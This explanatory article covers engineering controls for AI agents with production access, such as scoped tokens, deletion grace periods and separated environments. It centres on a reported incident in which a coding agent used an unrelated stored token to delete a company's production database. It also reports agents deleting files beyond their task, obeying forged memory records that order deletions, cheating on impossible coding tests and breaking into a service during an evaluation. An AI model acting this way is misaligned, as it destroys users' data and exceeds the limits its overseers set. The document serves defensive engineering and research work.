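# Limiting AI agents with production access: scoped tokens, soft deletion and separated environments

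## How an AI agent reaches production, and how one deleted a database

An AI agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a request for an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. Companies use agents to write code, repair servers and manage cloud accounts, and some can reach production, the live systems and data that users depend on. An agent with this access can delete a database, change infrastructure or spend money within seconds, often before anyone has read what it is doing.

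Engineers limit this damage with controls outside the model: credentials that permit only the task at hand, deletions that somebody can undo, test systems with no path to live ones, and checks on risky requests before they run. Administrators built most of these controls before AI agents existed, to guard against careless colleagues, stolen passwords and faulty scripts.

### From a model's text to an action

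A language model only produces text. The harness, the program around the model, turns some of that text into actions. It gives the model the user's task, standing instructions and a list of tools, such as one that runs a command on the user's computer and one that edits a file. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and gives the inputs it needs. The harness reads the call, runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation, and the model then writes its next call based on the updated conversation. A coding agent may repeat this loop many times in a single task.

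The harness can block a call or hold it until the user approves. If it does neither, the command runs with whatever access the harness has on that machine. A coding tool on a developer's laptop can often read everything the developer can.

Now suppose the command sends a request over the internet to a cloud provider's API (application programming interface), the set of operations that the provider offers to other programs. The request includes a token, a string that proves to the service that its bearer may act. Whoever holds the token has its permissions. The service checks that the token is valid and covers the operation, then carries out the request. A person, a nightly script and a language model can all send the same request, and the service has no easy way to tell which of them sent it. The request also doesn't include the user's instructions, so if an agent has been told to work only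 on a test system, the service doesn't receive that restriction.

So a great deal depends on the token's scope, meaning the operations, resources, environment and period for which it is valid. An environment is one complete running copy of a system. Production is the live copy, and staging is a copy on which developers try changes before release. The two are often in the same provider account, and a token for the whole account then reaches both. Such a token has a large blast radius, the engineers' term for everything that one mistaken action or misused credential can damage.

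Three older ideas from computer security apply here. Least privilege means that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, however the request arrives. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for a purpose its owner did not want. The first two ideas come from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. The third comes from a 1988 note by Norm Hardy about a compiler that overwrote a billing file because a user had named it as the output file.

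An AI agent is unusually prone to becoming a confused deputy because its next action depends on all the text in its context, including error messages and file contents. It can therefore go wrong even without an attacker.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, to handle reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting provider. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted that database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied on the company's blog the following Tuesday with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of how the deletion happened.

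On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the agent was doing what Crane calls a routine task in the staging environment. It ran in Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail was not the one the system expected. Crane does not describe the task or the mismatch further. A cautious engineer would have stopped and asked, but the agent set about fixing the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which a Railway service keeps its data.

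It needed a token to do that, and it used one from a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers reach a service, through Railway's command-line tool. He writes that nothing warned him when he created it that it could do anything else.

The agent then sent Railway's API a single request containing the token, a volume's identifier and the name of one operation, `volumeDelete`. The token was valid and its permissions covered the operation, so Railway's servers carried it out immediately, with no confirmation step. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds by Crane's count, and it erased the live data and left PocketOS unable to see the volume's backups.

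The agent was working on staging, but the identifier it sent belonged to a production volume. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how that identifier ended up in a staging task. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, but that text is poor evidence, for reasons given below.

Within ten minutes Crane had written publicly to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and to Abdelwahab. Cooper first replied, as Crane quotes him, that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had evals (tests of how an AI system behaves) for it. Abdelwahab describes such tests for the agent built into Railway's own dashboard. Those tests would not stop another company's agent from calling the API with a valid token.

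Crane restored the most recent backup PocketOS could still use, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe (a payment processor) payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. Stripe was still billing the newest customers, but their accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane expected reconciling the records to take weeks.

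According to Crane's own post, he had waited more than 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data, and by then his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports this wait as an outage of more than 30 hours.

The recovery came over the weekend or just after it. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, says Crane announced it on Sunday, while Farrant says Monday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the post, dated Monday 27 April. Time zones may explain the difference. Crane and Cooper both told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS has all its data back.

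### Where the two accounts differ

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree most sharply about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root" (root is the Unix administrator account, which has unrestricted access) and that Railway does not limit tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway has several levels of token, some much narrower, and that this one had the widest level, which gives access to the entire account.

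The record supports Railway on whether tokens could be limited by environment and resource. Railway's *Public API Reference*, as it stood in August 2025, already described project tokens that worked only within a single environment of a single project. Crane has the better case on limiting tokens by operation. In August 2026, a user called dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a token that could read but not delete, and the pinned answer from the community was that Railway had none. The exception is the permissions that a user can grant to a third-party application when logging in to it through Railway, but Crane's token was not issued that way.

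Even if Crane had chosen a token limited to one environment, it might have permitted the same deletion. Custom domains mostly belong to live services, so the token would probably have been for production, and it could have deleted the volume unless Railway withheld `volumeDelete` from project tokens. Only a token limited by operation would clearly have allowed PocketOS to manage domains without also allowing volume deletion.

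Abdelwahab concedes part of Crane's complaint. He writes that the process of creating a token did not make the right access level obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. In June 2026, Railway's *Public API* guide still recommended the account token for personal scripts and for local development, where coding agents do much of their work. That token reaches all of a user's resources and workspaces.

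The second dispute is about backups. Crane argues that Railway stored a volume's backups inside that volume, so they were useless if the volume was lost. He is quoting Railway's documentation almost word for word. Railway's *Backups* includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Railway is blunter in its guide for Postgres, a widely used database program. It tells customers that these backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume, and that they should export separate copies for that.

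Abdelwahab answers that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups", whether or not the customer has configured any. He adds that the deletion cascaded to the records of PocketOS's backups, which made those backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He does not say which set of backups the restored data came from.

Both men can be right, because they are describing different copies. As far as anyone outside Railway could tell, the backups Crane could see and restore himself were deleted with the volume. Other copies survived, but he could neither see nor use them without Railway's staff, and he had no reason to count on them. For more than a day, the company could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Such backups do protect the data in the end, but a business owner can't plan around them while waiting to learn whether they can be restored.

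They also disagree about how to describe the cause. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions and had called an old API operation that lacked Railway's delay on deletions. But Crane says nobody gave the agent that token for the task, and Abdelwahab also writes that the agent found it on the user's machine.

Railway was responsible for the missing delay, though. A customer who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. On Railway's forum, sungkhum asked what the company would change, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and a reply on Railway's behalf confirmed that only dashboard deletions had included the grace period. The API did check the caller's authority on every request, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation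 requires, but the agent used the API and so had no grace period to protect against a mistake. Railway has since extended the grace period to the API.

Crane also objects that Railway was promoting a server for AI agents built on the same token system. The server uses MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, and Railway had advertised it the day before the deletion. Abdelwahab describes it as the safer route because the user logs in through a browser and picks which projects the agent may reach, the tokens are short-lived and not stored on disk, and the agent gets only a fixed list of tools. A fixed list rules out only the operations missing from it, so he goes too far in concluding from it that an agent on this server cannot "go rogue". The agent at PocketOS did not use this server, so the incident is not evidence of how well it works.

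Others blamed Crane. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* notes that he was criticised on social media, and one person replied in the thread sungkhum opened that a customer is fine as long as no production key sits in a random file. This is partly right, since the deletion would not have happened in this way without the file. But it is a lot to expect a small company to recognise a token as a production key when the token's owner believed it could only edit web addresses.

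### The agent's written "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, and its reply became the most widely quoted part of the incident. The agent said it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive action nobody requested without first understanding it, and had not read Railway's documentation. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote. Crane treats this as the agent "on the record", and as proof that the safety rules in Cursor's instructions and in his own project both failed.

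The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The model wrote it afterwards, when asked about the disaster. By then the conversation presumably contained the rules, the command and its consequences, and a model can turn that material into a fluent, contrite explanation whatever had produced the command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes much the same point, noting that these systems generate text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and that earlier research has found they tend to tell users what the users appear to want to hear. A differently worded question might well have drawn a different account.

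Some of the agent's text can be checked against other sources. In it, the agent quotes a rule against destructive commands, and Crane confirms that the rules it cites match Cursor's documented instructions and his own. The quoted rule is about git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, and does not mention storage volumes. The agent argues that the rule also covers volumes because deleting one is worse. A reader may accept that argument and still doubt that the agent broke an explicit rule when it sent the request.

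The claims about guessing and not understanding are harder to use because they describe a process that nobody observed. The full session log would be better evidence, since it would include what the model wrote before the deletion, which files it opened and what each command returned. Crane's post reproduces only the final request. Abdelwahab's version, in which the agent judged deletion to be a reasonable step toward fixing something else, is plausible, but it is also an interpretation based on the same few facts.

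The confession matters little for prevention, because Railway's servers would have carried out that request from a careless agent, a confused one or a thief with a copy of the token.

### Where a control outside the model would have held

Crane stresses that he was using what he considered the best model on the market, with explicit safety rules, in a leading coding tool. He concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that enforcement belongs in the token system, the API and the code that handles deletions. The incident shows fairly precisely where a safeguard other than a written rule would have changed the outcome, though one case cannot establish how often written rules fail.

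The earliest such point came before the agent started. The token was in a file the agent could read, and a search of the machine for stored credentials would have found it. Removing it would have blocked this route, although a developer's computer often holds several other credentials that would have worked too.

If the token's scope had been limited to domain changes, Railway would have refused the deletion and returned an error to the agent. PocketOS could not have arranged this on its own, because Railway did not offer tokens limited in that way. Crane asks providers to let customers limit a token by operation, environment and resource together.

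Separating the environments would have protected production even if the agent had made the same mistake. If staging had been in its own account and the agent's machine had held no production credential, PocketOS would have lost only a test copy to a deletion meant for staging.

Cursor could have held the command and asked a person before running it, or Railway could have asked the account's owner to confirm the deletion. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests requiring the name of the volume to be typed, but an agent that can compose an API request can usually supply a name too. His other suggestion, a text message or an email to the owner, is better, provided that the agent has no access to the phone or the inbox.

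Once Railway had accepted the request, PocketOS could only try to recover the data. If the 48-hour delay that already existed in the dashboard had applied to this request, PocketOS could have restored the volume on Friday afternoon and suffered only an interruption. Without that delay, it needed a recent copy of its data outside the volume, preferably where the agent's token could not reach it, but the copy it had was three months old.

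Restoring the data took half an hour once Cooper and Crane had spoken. Most of the delay came from finding out whether anyone could restore it and reaching the person who would. Crane therefore asks providers to publish how quickly they commit to recovering a customer's data. PocketOS could have learned some of this earlier by trying to restore its own database as if the volume had been deleted.

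## What a written instruction can and cannot prevent

Safety rules in the prompt did not stop the agent at PocketOS, and Crane concluded that such rules are only advice. Measuring how well they work takes repeated trials, and researchers have published several sets of these trials since May 2026.

### Lower odds and missing permissions

A written rule against deletion makes a model less likely to send a deletion request, perhaps much less likely. If the model sends one anyway, the rule has no further effect, but the service will refuse the request if the agent lacks permission to delete. It will do so whether the model failed to apply the rule, misinterpreted it or produced a reason to override it.

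A written instruction can make a destructive action unlikely, while a permission check can refuse it, and this difference matters more as the agent is used more. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes a destructive error in one session out of 1,000. The chance of 1,000 sessions without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. In general, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of an error in one session and n is the number of sessions. A better instruction that cuts p tenfold lowers the chance over 1,000 sessions to about 10%, but over 10,000 sessions it is again about 63%. Thirty developers who each start five sessions a day reach 10,000 sessions in 67 working days.

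The formula assumes that sessions are independent and all carry the same risk. Real sessions share a model, a prompt, a code repository and often a token, so errors tend to cluster. Suppose nine teams in ten have a set-up in which the error never happens, and the tenth has one in which it happens in 1% of sessions. The average is still 0.1%, or one loss per team over 1,000 sessions. But a team picked at random now has only a 10% chance of any loss over those sessions, while each team with the faulty set-up can expect ten. A clean first hundred sessions wouldn't show that a team is safe, because a team with the faulty set-up has a 37% chance of getting through them without a loss.

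External controls also fail, usually because someone set them up wrongly. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful deletion about once in every 1,000 sessions, and there is a 5% chance that its token permits deletion when the team believes it doesn't. The token's permissions are the same in every session, so the chance of a loss is about 3% over the first 1,000 sessions and never rises above 5%, however long the agent runs. A check that judges each request separately, such as a classifier, and misses 5% of the bad ones has a similar risk of a loss over 1,000 sessions. Over 100,000 sessions, it lets through five harmful deletions on average, and the chance of at least one is above 99%.

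These calculations treat the agent's error and the faulty control as independent, which understates the risk. An agent that is blocked may look for another way through, as the one at PocketOS did, and that makes it more likely to find the faulty control.

### What a clear statement of scope achieves

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) reports how often coding agents took overeager actions, meaning actions the user had not authorised, during harmless tasks with no attacker involved. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is the only copy of the production credentials. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four products tested on this scenario deleted the credentials.

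Each scenario contains traps, which are out-of-scope actions that Qu and colleagues defined in advance. They kept a scenario only if a cautious script set off fewer traps than a reckless one, so that the result would depend on the agent's care. They recorded shell commands and the agent's internal tool calls, compared the files before and after, and used fixed rules to decide whether the agent had set off a trap. They tested 15 combinations of four agent products (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open platform OpenHands) and six underlying models on the benchmark's 500 scenarios, for a total of about 7,500 runs.

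The test of written instructions used a separate set of 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a few lines of text stating which actions the user consented to. Without this statement, the share of overeager runs in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.6. The well-known 0.0% result therefore comes from Claude Code running another company's model. The statement prevented at least three-quarters of the overeager runs with each of the three models.

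Qu and colleagues present this mainly as a problem for test designers, because a test no longer measures whether an agent can work out the boundary if the prompt states it. People who run agents have good reason to state the boundary, since the agent then doesn't have to work it out.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand, and in a repeat with a different random seed, the MiniMax figure without the statement was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. The main benchmark also varied the prompt style, the number of files and the distractions. There, an explicit out-of-scope marking lowered Claude Code's rate by only 2.6 points with GLM-4.6 and 3.1 points with MiniMax-M2.7, and both differences could be due to chance.

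Zero failures in 76 runs also does not show that the failure rate is zero. The 95% confidence interval extends to 4.8%, 48 times the rate in the illustration above. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 independent runs with no failures.

An instruction also reduced cheating on coding tests, according to All Things How's account of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the safety report published with the model). Without the instruction, Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks. With an instruction against cheating, it did so in 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 also started at 45%, but the instruction reduced its rate only to 37.5%.

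### The harness counted for more than the model

Qu and colleagues found that the rates changed more when they changed the product around the model, which they call the framework and which includes the harness, built-in instructions and tools, than when they changed the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which they class as permissive, had rates of 5.4–27.7% across the three models that all four products shared. OpenHands, which they describe as asking before it continues, had rates of 0.2–4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code, a difference of 26.6 points. The largest gap between two models in the same product was 15.9 points.

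Asking for permission may not explain the difference between the products, because they also have different standing instructions and tools. OpenHands had ten minutes per task where the others had five, and its rates exclude the runs that timed out. Testing a single product with asking turned on and off would settle the question, but the researchers didn't do this. They also describe the benchmark as observing agents with the permission gate disabled, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on permission gates.

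The automatic judge flags slightly too many runs as overeager. Two people reviewed 50 runs, 25 of which the judge had flagged. They confirmed 19 of those and added none. Most of the false alarms came from one category, which covers files that change between a check and their use. In a repeat run, that category accounted for roughly 2 of Claude Code's 12 points and none of OpenHands's, so it explains only a small part of the gap.

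The same repeat gives reason to worry about deletions, because in the clean-up scenarios OpenHands overstepped in 20% of runs and Claude Code in 8%. These figures come from a small number of runs and a different mix of models.

A follow-up by several of the same researchers makes it even harder to call any one harness safe. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 10,000 harmless tasks on the same four products with five models and recorded overeager behaviour in 19.51% of them. The rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. One task was only to move an old database to a new layout. All four products opened a file of production credentials and copied what they found into their output or logs, although a reference to the stored setting would have been enough.

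The harness accounted for 56% of the explained variation in SNARE and the model for 21%, with the rest down to particular combinations. That agrees with the earlier paper. The ranking does not, as the results for the one model version that both studies used with all four products make plain:

| Product, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qu and colleagues, *Overeager Coding Agents* | Qu and colleagues, *SNARE* |
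|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands went from best to worst. SNARE counts a run as overeager if the agent leaves behind an extra file or removes one when the scenario didn't provide for it, even if the user might not have minded. If OpenHands tends to leave extra files, that rule could explain much of the reversal. SNARE also adds pressure to the prompts and steers its runs towards scenarios in which the agent has already been overeager. Qu and colleagues therefore call 19.51% an elicitation rate, which measures how often their method could provoke the behaviour, not how often it occurs in ordinary work.

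Both studies found that a harness can greatly change a model's behaviour. Which harness produces more careful behaviour depends on the test, so choosing a particular product is a poor substitute for limiting what it can access.

### When somebody forges the instruction

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) studied agents whose instructions had been tampered with, whereas nobody was trying to mislead the agents in those two studies. The agent manages files and has a tool that deletes them. Its memory holds a genuine instruction to preserve a folder and a forged record written to appear authorized to order a deletion. Leong tested 50 wordings of the forgery ten times each on 29 models, which gave 14,294 usable trials.

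The corrected version of the paper, from October 2026, gives three rates at which the models obeyed the forgery, all from the same trials. Under the rule Leong fixed in advance, a deletion counted only if the call named the protected folder, and the average rate was 1.21%. But the models mostly named the parent folder, and those calls didn't count, although deleting a parent folder normally removes everything inside it. Including them raises the rate to 12.9%, and including every deletion call, whatever its target, raises it to 20.2%.

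The middle figure comes closest to measuring what an owner wants to know, which is whether the folder would have survived. However, Leong chose the rule after seeing the data, the deletions were simulated, and the 29 models were just the ones available. Still, if one scoring choice can move a measured rate tenfold, a single published value of p is a poor basis for planning.

Defences written into the prompt worked on some models but were fragile. In one round of 100 trials per model, they cut compliance from 100% to 1% in GPT-4.1-mini and to zero in three others. GPT-5.5 never complied with a forgery full of urgent, official-sounding markers, but complied in 80–100% of trials when Leong rephrased the request calmly. An automated attacker that could revise its wording got past GPT-4.1-mini's best single defence within 50 attempts, though 900 attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 all failed.

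An explicit prohibition shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. With one fixed forgery, OpenAI's o4-mini attempted the deletion in 96% of trials when the standing instructions did not rule out deletion. When the instructions allowed only reading and forbade deletion, it still attempted the deletion in 40.5% of trials. Leong changed the user's request along with the instructions, so the prohibition may not account for the whole drop. With newly written forgeries, the rate was zero under both sets of instructions.

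A measured rate can also change without the customer changing anything. Under identical conditions, GPT-4.1 carried out the deletion in 1 of 126 trials on one version of the provider's servers and in 16 of 74 on another, although customers request both versions by the same model name.

### The same models behind an outside check

Leong then placed a check between the model and a real directory of files. The check passed a memory record to the model only if the record had a valid signature, and allowed a deletion only if the program running the agent held a token for the relevant folder. The model never saw the token, and the check used the path in the model's request.

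In 750 of the 1,350 trials, the record was forged, altered, out of date, reused or unsigned, and the check rejected every one before the model received anything. In the other 600, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro read a validly signed record and could act. The models tried 83 times to delete a file outside a token's scope, but no such file was deleted in any trial.

The trials show that the code does what its author intended, including on the awkward paths that real models write, but they do not establish an attack success rate of zero. The check is deterministic and computes a mismatch whenever the signature is wrong, so running it 750 times repeats much the same calculation. Leong therefore calls the trials a test of correctness. A test of robustness would need opponents who study the check and adapt to it, steal the signing key, or exploit the moment between the check and the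 deletion, and the trials included none of these. The 83 attempts also came from only sixteen different texts.

A control can be wrong without anyone noticing. Of the 83 attempts, 34 went through a symbolic link, an entry in one folder that points to another. The check that Leong used follows the link before deciding, and it refused all 34. Leong also recorded the verdicts of the check from an earlier version of the experiment, which only reads the path as text and would have approved all 34. A team using the older check would probably have trusted it, because it would have stopped all the plainer attempts.

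The check also covered only the tools it knew about. The tool for listing files had no restriction on where it looked.

Permissions cannot prevent an unwanted deletion that falls within their scope. In 42 sandbox trials, a signed record contained a request for an unwanted deletion inside the folder that the token covered, and the agent deleted the files in 31 of them. This is another example of the confused deputy problem. The permission check correctly allowed the deletions because they were within scope. Narrowing the scope limits the damage from such a mistake, but within that scope the owner has to rely on being able to undo the deletion or on somebody approving it first.

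Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, though they work for Redpanda, which runs a commercial version of the system they tested. They gave prompted agents the same tasks with and without a checking program between the agent and its tools. The program could refuse a call, narrow a query or remove fields from the reply. The tools imitated two common systems for tracking office work, and in some tasks an attacker adapted to the agent's answers.

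The evaluation covered 3,621 trials with four models. A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, a protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The starting rate was high because the tasks were built around protected data, and the evaluation did not cover controls on writing to production systems, so the results apply more to leaks than to deletions. The boundary also failed to prevent four answers from reconstructing a protected value that the agent had never received.

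Agents completed 79.1% of the tasks without the check and 60.9% with it. Millstone and colleagues reply that runs which were both useful and safe became about 22 percentage points more common, and this is the better measure for an owner of sensitive data. But a team whose agent now fails at about four tasks in ten will be tempted to widen the agent's permissions until the limit no longer restricts it in practice.

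### Whether better models will make the limits unnecessary

Models are improving quickly, and their error rate may soon be too small to justify the trouble of limiting agents' access. Anthropic's tests of whether its models take destructive actions in a simulated production system offer evidence for this. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card, reports failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 (the model at PocketOS) and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

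OpenAI reports a similar improvement in its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. In the launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when running without its production safeguards, compared with 0% for Astra. In its safety overview, OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including those that could cause data loss, in simulated browsing and office work.

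These are large gains, and a customer who can choose should take them. But the developers measured them on their own models, with tests designed to provoke trouble, so none of the percentages can be used as the value of p in an ordinary working session.

Newer models don't consistently do better, either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 tends to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more than GPT-5.5 did, though the rates remain low. On OpenAI's test of whether a model overwrites a user's work, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but the two scored the same when completing the task also counted. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them, so some of the behavior that seems to come from a model may have come from its prompt. Anthropic's June 2026 system card rates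 Claude Mythos 5 slightly below Mythos Preview on alignment and reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

Growth in use can also cancel the gain. If the tenfold improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview carried over to daily work, a company could run ten times as many sessions at the same overall risk. Companies are likely to run many more sessions, because they give a more reliable agent more work and less supervision.

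On a broader measure, the latest gain is smaller than the fall from 48% to zero suggests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Halving the rate of misbehaviour per session is useful, but running twice as many sessions brings the expected number of incidents back to where it was. According to the same article, OpenAI isolates Astra's test environments, restricts its access to networks and tools, and confines its commands to a sandbox. The company adopted these measures because of the model's hacking ability, not the risk of accidental deletion, but they also don't rely on the model behaving well.

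A clear instruction to a good model is enough when the agent can do only small, reversible harm, such as damaging a scratch copy that somebody can rebuild in five minutes. In that case, limiting the agent's access would not be worth the failed tasks that Millstone and colleagues counted. Relying on an instruction to protect the only copy of a customer database would require a far larger improvement in the model than anyone has demonstrated.

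### Instructions in long sessions

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long session exceeds that limit. One remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a shortened version. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes a model trained to work this way over millions of tokens (here, pieces of text, not credentials) in a single task.

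If the shortened version of the conversation omits a restriction, the model writes its later requests without it. A rule that the harness resends with every call should survive, but a remark the user made two hours earlier, such as "leave the billing tables alone", is more likely to be lost.

No one appears to have published a measurement of how often a safety instruction disappears in this way. The studies above don't provide one, because Qu and colleagues stopped each run in their first benchmark after five or ten minutes, and Leong allowed at most 15 model calls per trial in the comparison of wordings. The risk is plausible but of unknown size, and it does not apply to a token's permissions, which do not depend on the length of the conversation.

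### What may stay in the prompt

For each rule, the owner can ask what would happen if the agent ignored it once. If somebody would notice and fix the mistake in a few minutes, the rule belongs in the prompt. Rules about coding style, file naming, preferred libraries and summary length are of this kind.

The prompt should not be the only safeguard against anything that is hard or impossible to reverse. "Do not touch production", "read only", "spend no more than $50" and "no changes this week" describe permissions. If they exist only in the prompt, they work only when the model follows them. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a declared freeze on changes.

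These sentences are still worth writing down, because the paired test suggests that a plain statement of scope prevents many attempts, some of which might have succeeded through a gap in the permissions. The prompt can also explain why a limit exists. An agent that meets a refusal without an explanation may take it for a fault and try to fix it, much as the one at PocketOS did with its credential mismatch. It may do better if its instructions say that the staging token cannot delete volumes, that this is deliberate, and that a person should handle any deletion. Nobody seems to have measured how much such an explanation helps, but it takes only two lines, and the service will refuse the deletion even if the agent ignores them.

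## Finding the access an agent already has and removing stored credentials

Nobody can limit access they don't know about, so the first step is to list everything the agent could use, including credentials it was never meant to have. Crane, for example, didn't know that a token in an old file could delete PocketOS's database.

### Taking the inventory

Whoever takes the inventory should use the same machine and user account as the agent, in a terminal that the harness opened, because another account may have access to different files and settings. An agent that runs on a laptop and in a build system (the server that tests and releases code) needs a separate inventory for each.

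The list starts with identities, the names by which services identify the agent, and there are usually several. The operating-system account determines which files the agent can open. The developer may also have logged in to a cloud provider or a code host from the command line. Most such tools can print the current account, as `aws sts get-caller-identity` does for Amazon's cloud and `gh auth status` does for GitHub. A rented cloud server may have its own identity, and any program on the server can fetch that identity's credentials from a fixed network address. MCP servers often hold credentials too, and these belong on the list because the agent can use them through the server even if it can't read them.

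The next step is to find the credentials the agent can read. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026), a collection of incidents, lists the usual places: the `.aws` folder with Amazon keys, `.env` files with database passwords, the SSH keys that open other servers, and the command history. Environment variables, build settings and MCP server configuration files also need to be searched. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, according to Docker.

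A person or an ordinary script should search for stored credentials. If the agent does it, the secrets enter the model's context and perhaps the logs and the saved conversation. Scanning programs help, but they recognise known formats and can miss a token that looks like any other string of characters. Attackers have also used agents for this search. In August 2025, according to Docker, malicious versions of the build tool Nx checked whether the victim had Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q installed, and if so prompted that agent to look for credentials.

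Some credentials lead to others. A key to the company's password store opens every account in it, and permission to edit a release script may give an agent the same access as the key that the script uses. The search has to continue until it turns up no new access.

The last column of the inventory records what each credential can do. This information has to come from the service that accepts the credential, because a token's name isn't proof of its permissions. Some systems can list them. In Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many servers, the command is `kubectl auth can-i --list`. For other systems, somebody has to read the documentation or try the operation with a token of the same type on a throwaway account. Until somebody has checked, the safe entry is the widest access the provider gives to tokens of that type. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API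 Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, also recommend recording each connection's owner, environment, expiry date and method of replacement.

### Sorting the operations by what somebody can undo

A long list of permissions is hard to act on, so the next step is to sort the operations by how well the company could recover from a mistake. Some are reversible in minutes without loss, such as a bad change to code under version control. Others are reversible with some loss, as when an engineer restores last night's backup but the day's orders are gone. The irreversible ones include deleting the only copy of something, emailing every customer and publishing a password.

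The same operation can belong in different groups depending on the credential used, so each operation needs sorting separately for every credential that permits it. When PocketOS lost its database, Railway's customers could undo a volume deletion made in the dashboard but not one made through the API. A backup makes a deletion recoverable only if the credential that deletes the data can't also delete the backup.

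A hypothetical company sells booking software to sailing clubs. One of its developers runs a coding agent on a laptop that holds five credentials. The company has estimated what the worst single mistake with each credential would cost.

| Credential and location | Present use | Worst operation it permits | Can somebody undo it? | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub login in the command-line tool | Saving code | Overwriting the main version of the code | Yes, from any colleague's copy | $500 |
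| Staging database password in a `.env` file | Running tests | Deleting the staging database | Yes, a script rebuilds it | $1,000 |
| Cloud key in the `.aws` folder | Managing test servers | Deleting all the test servers | At a cost of several days' work | $6,000 |
| Email service key in an environment variable | Sending test messages | Emailing every customer | No | $12,500 |
| Hosting account token in a script from an old domain move | None | Deleting the production database and its backups | No | $480,000 |

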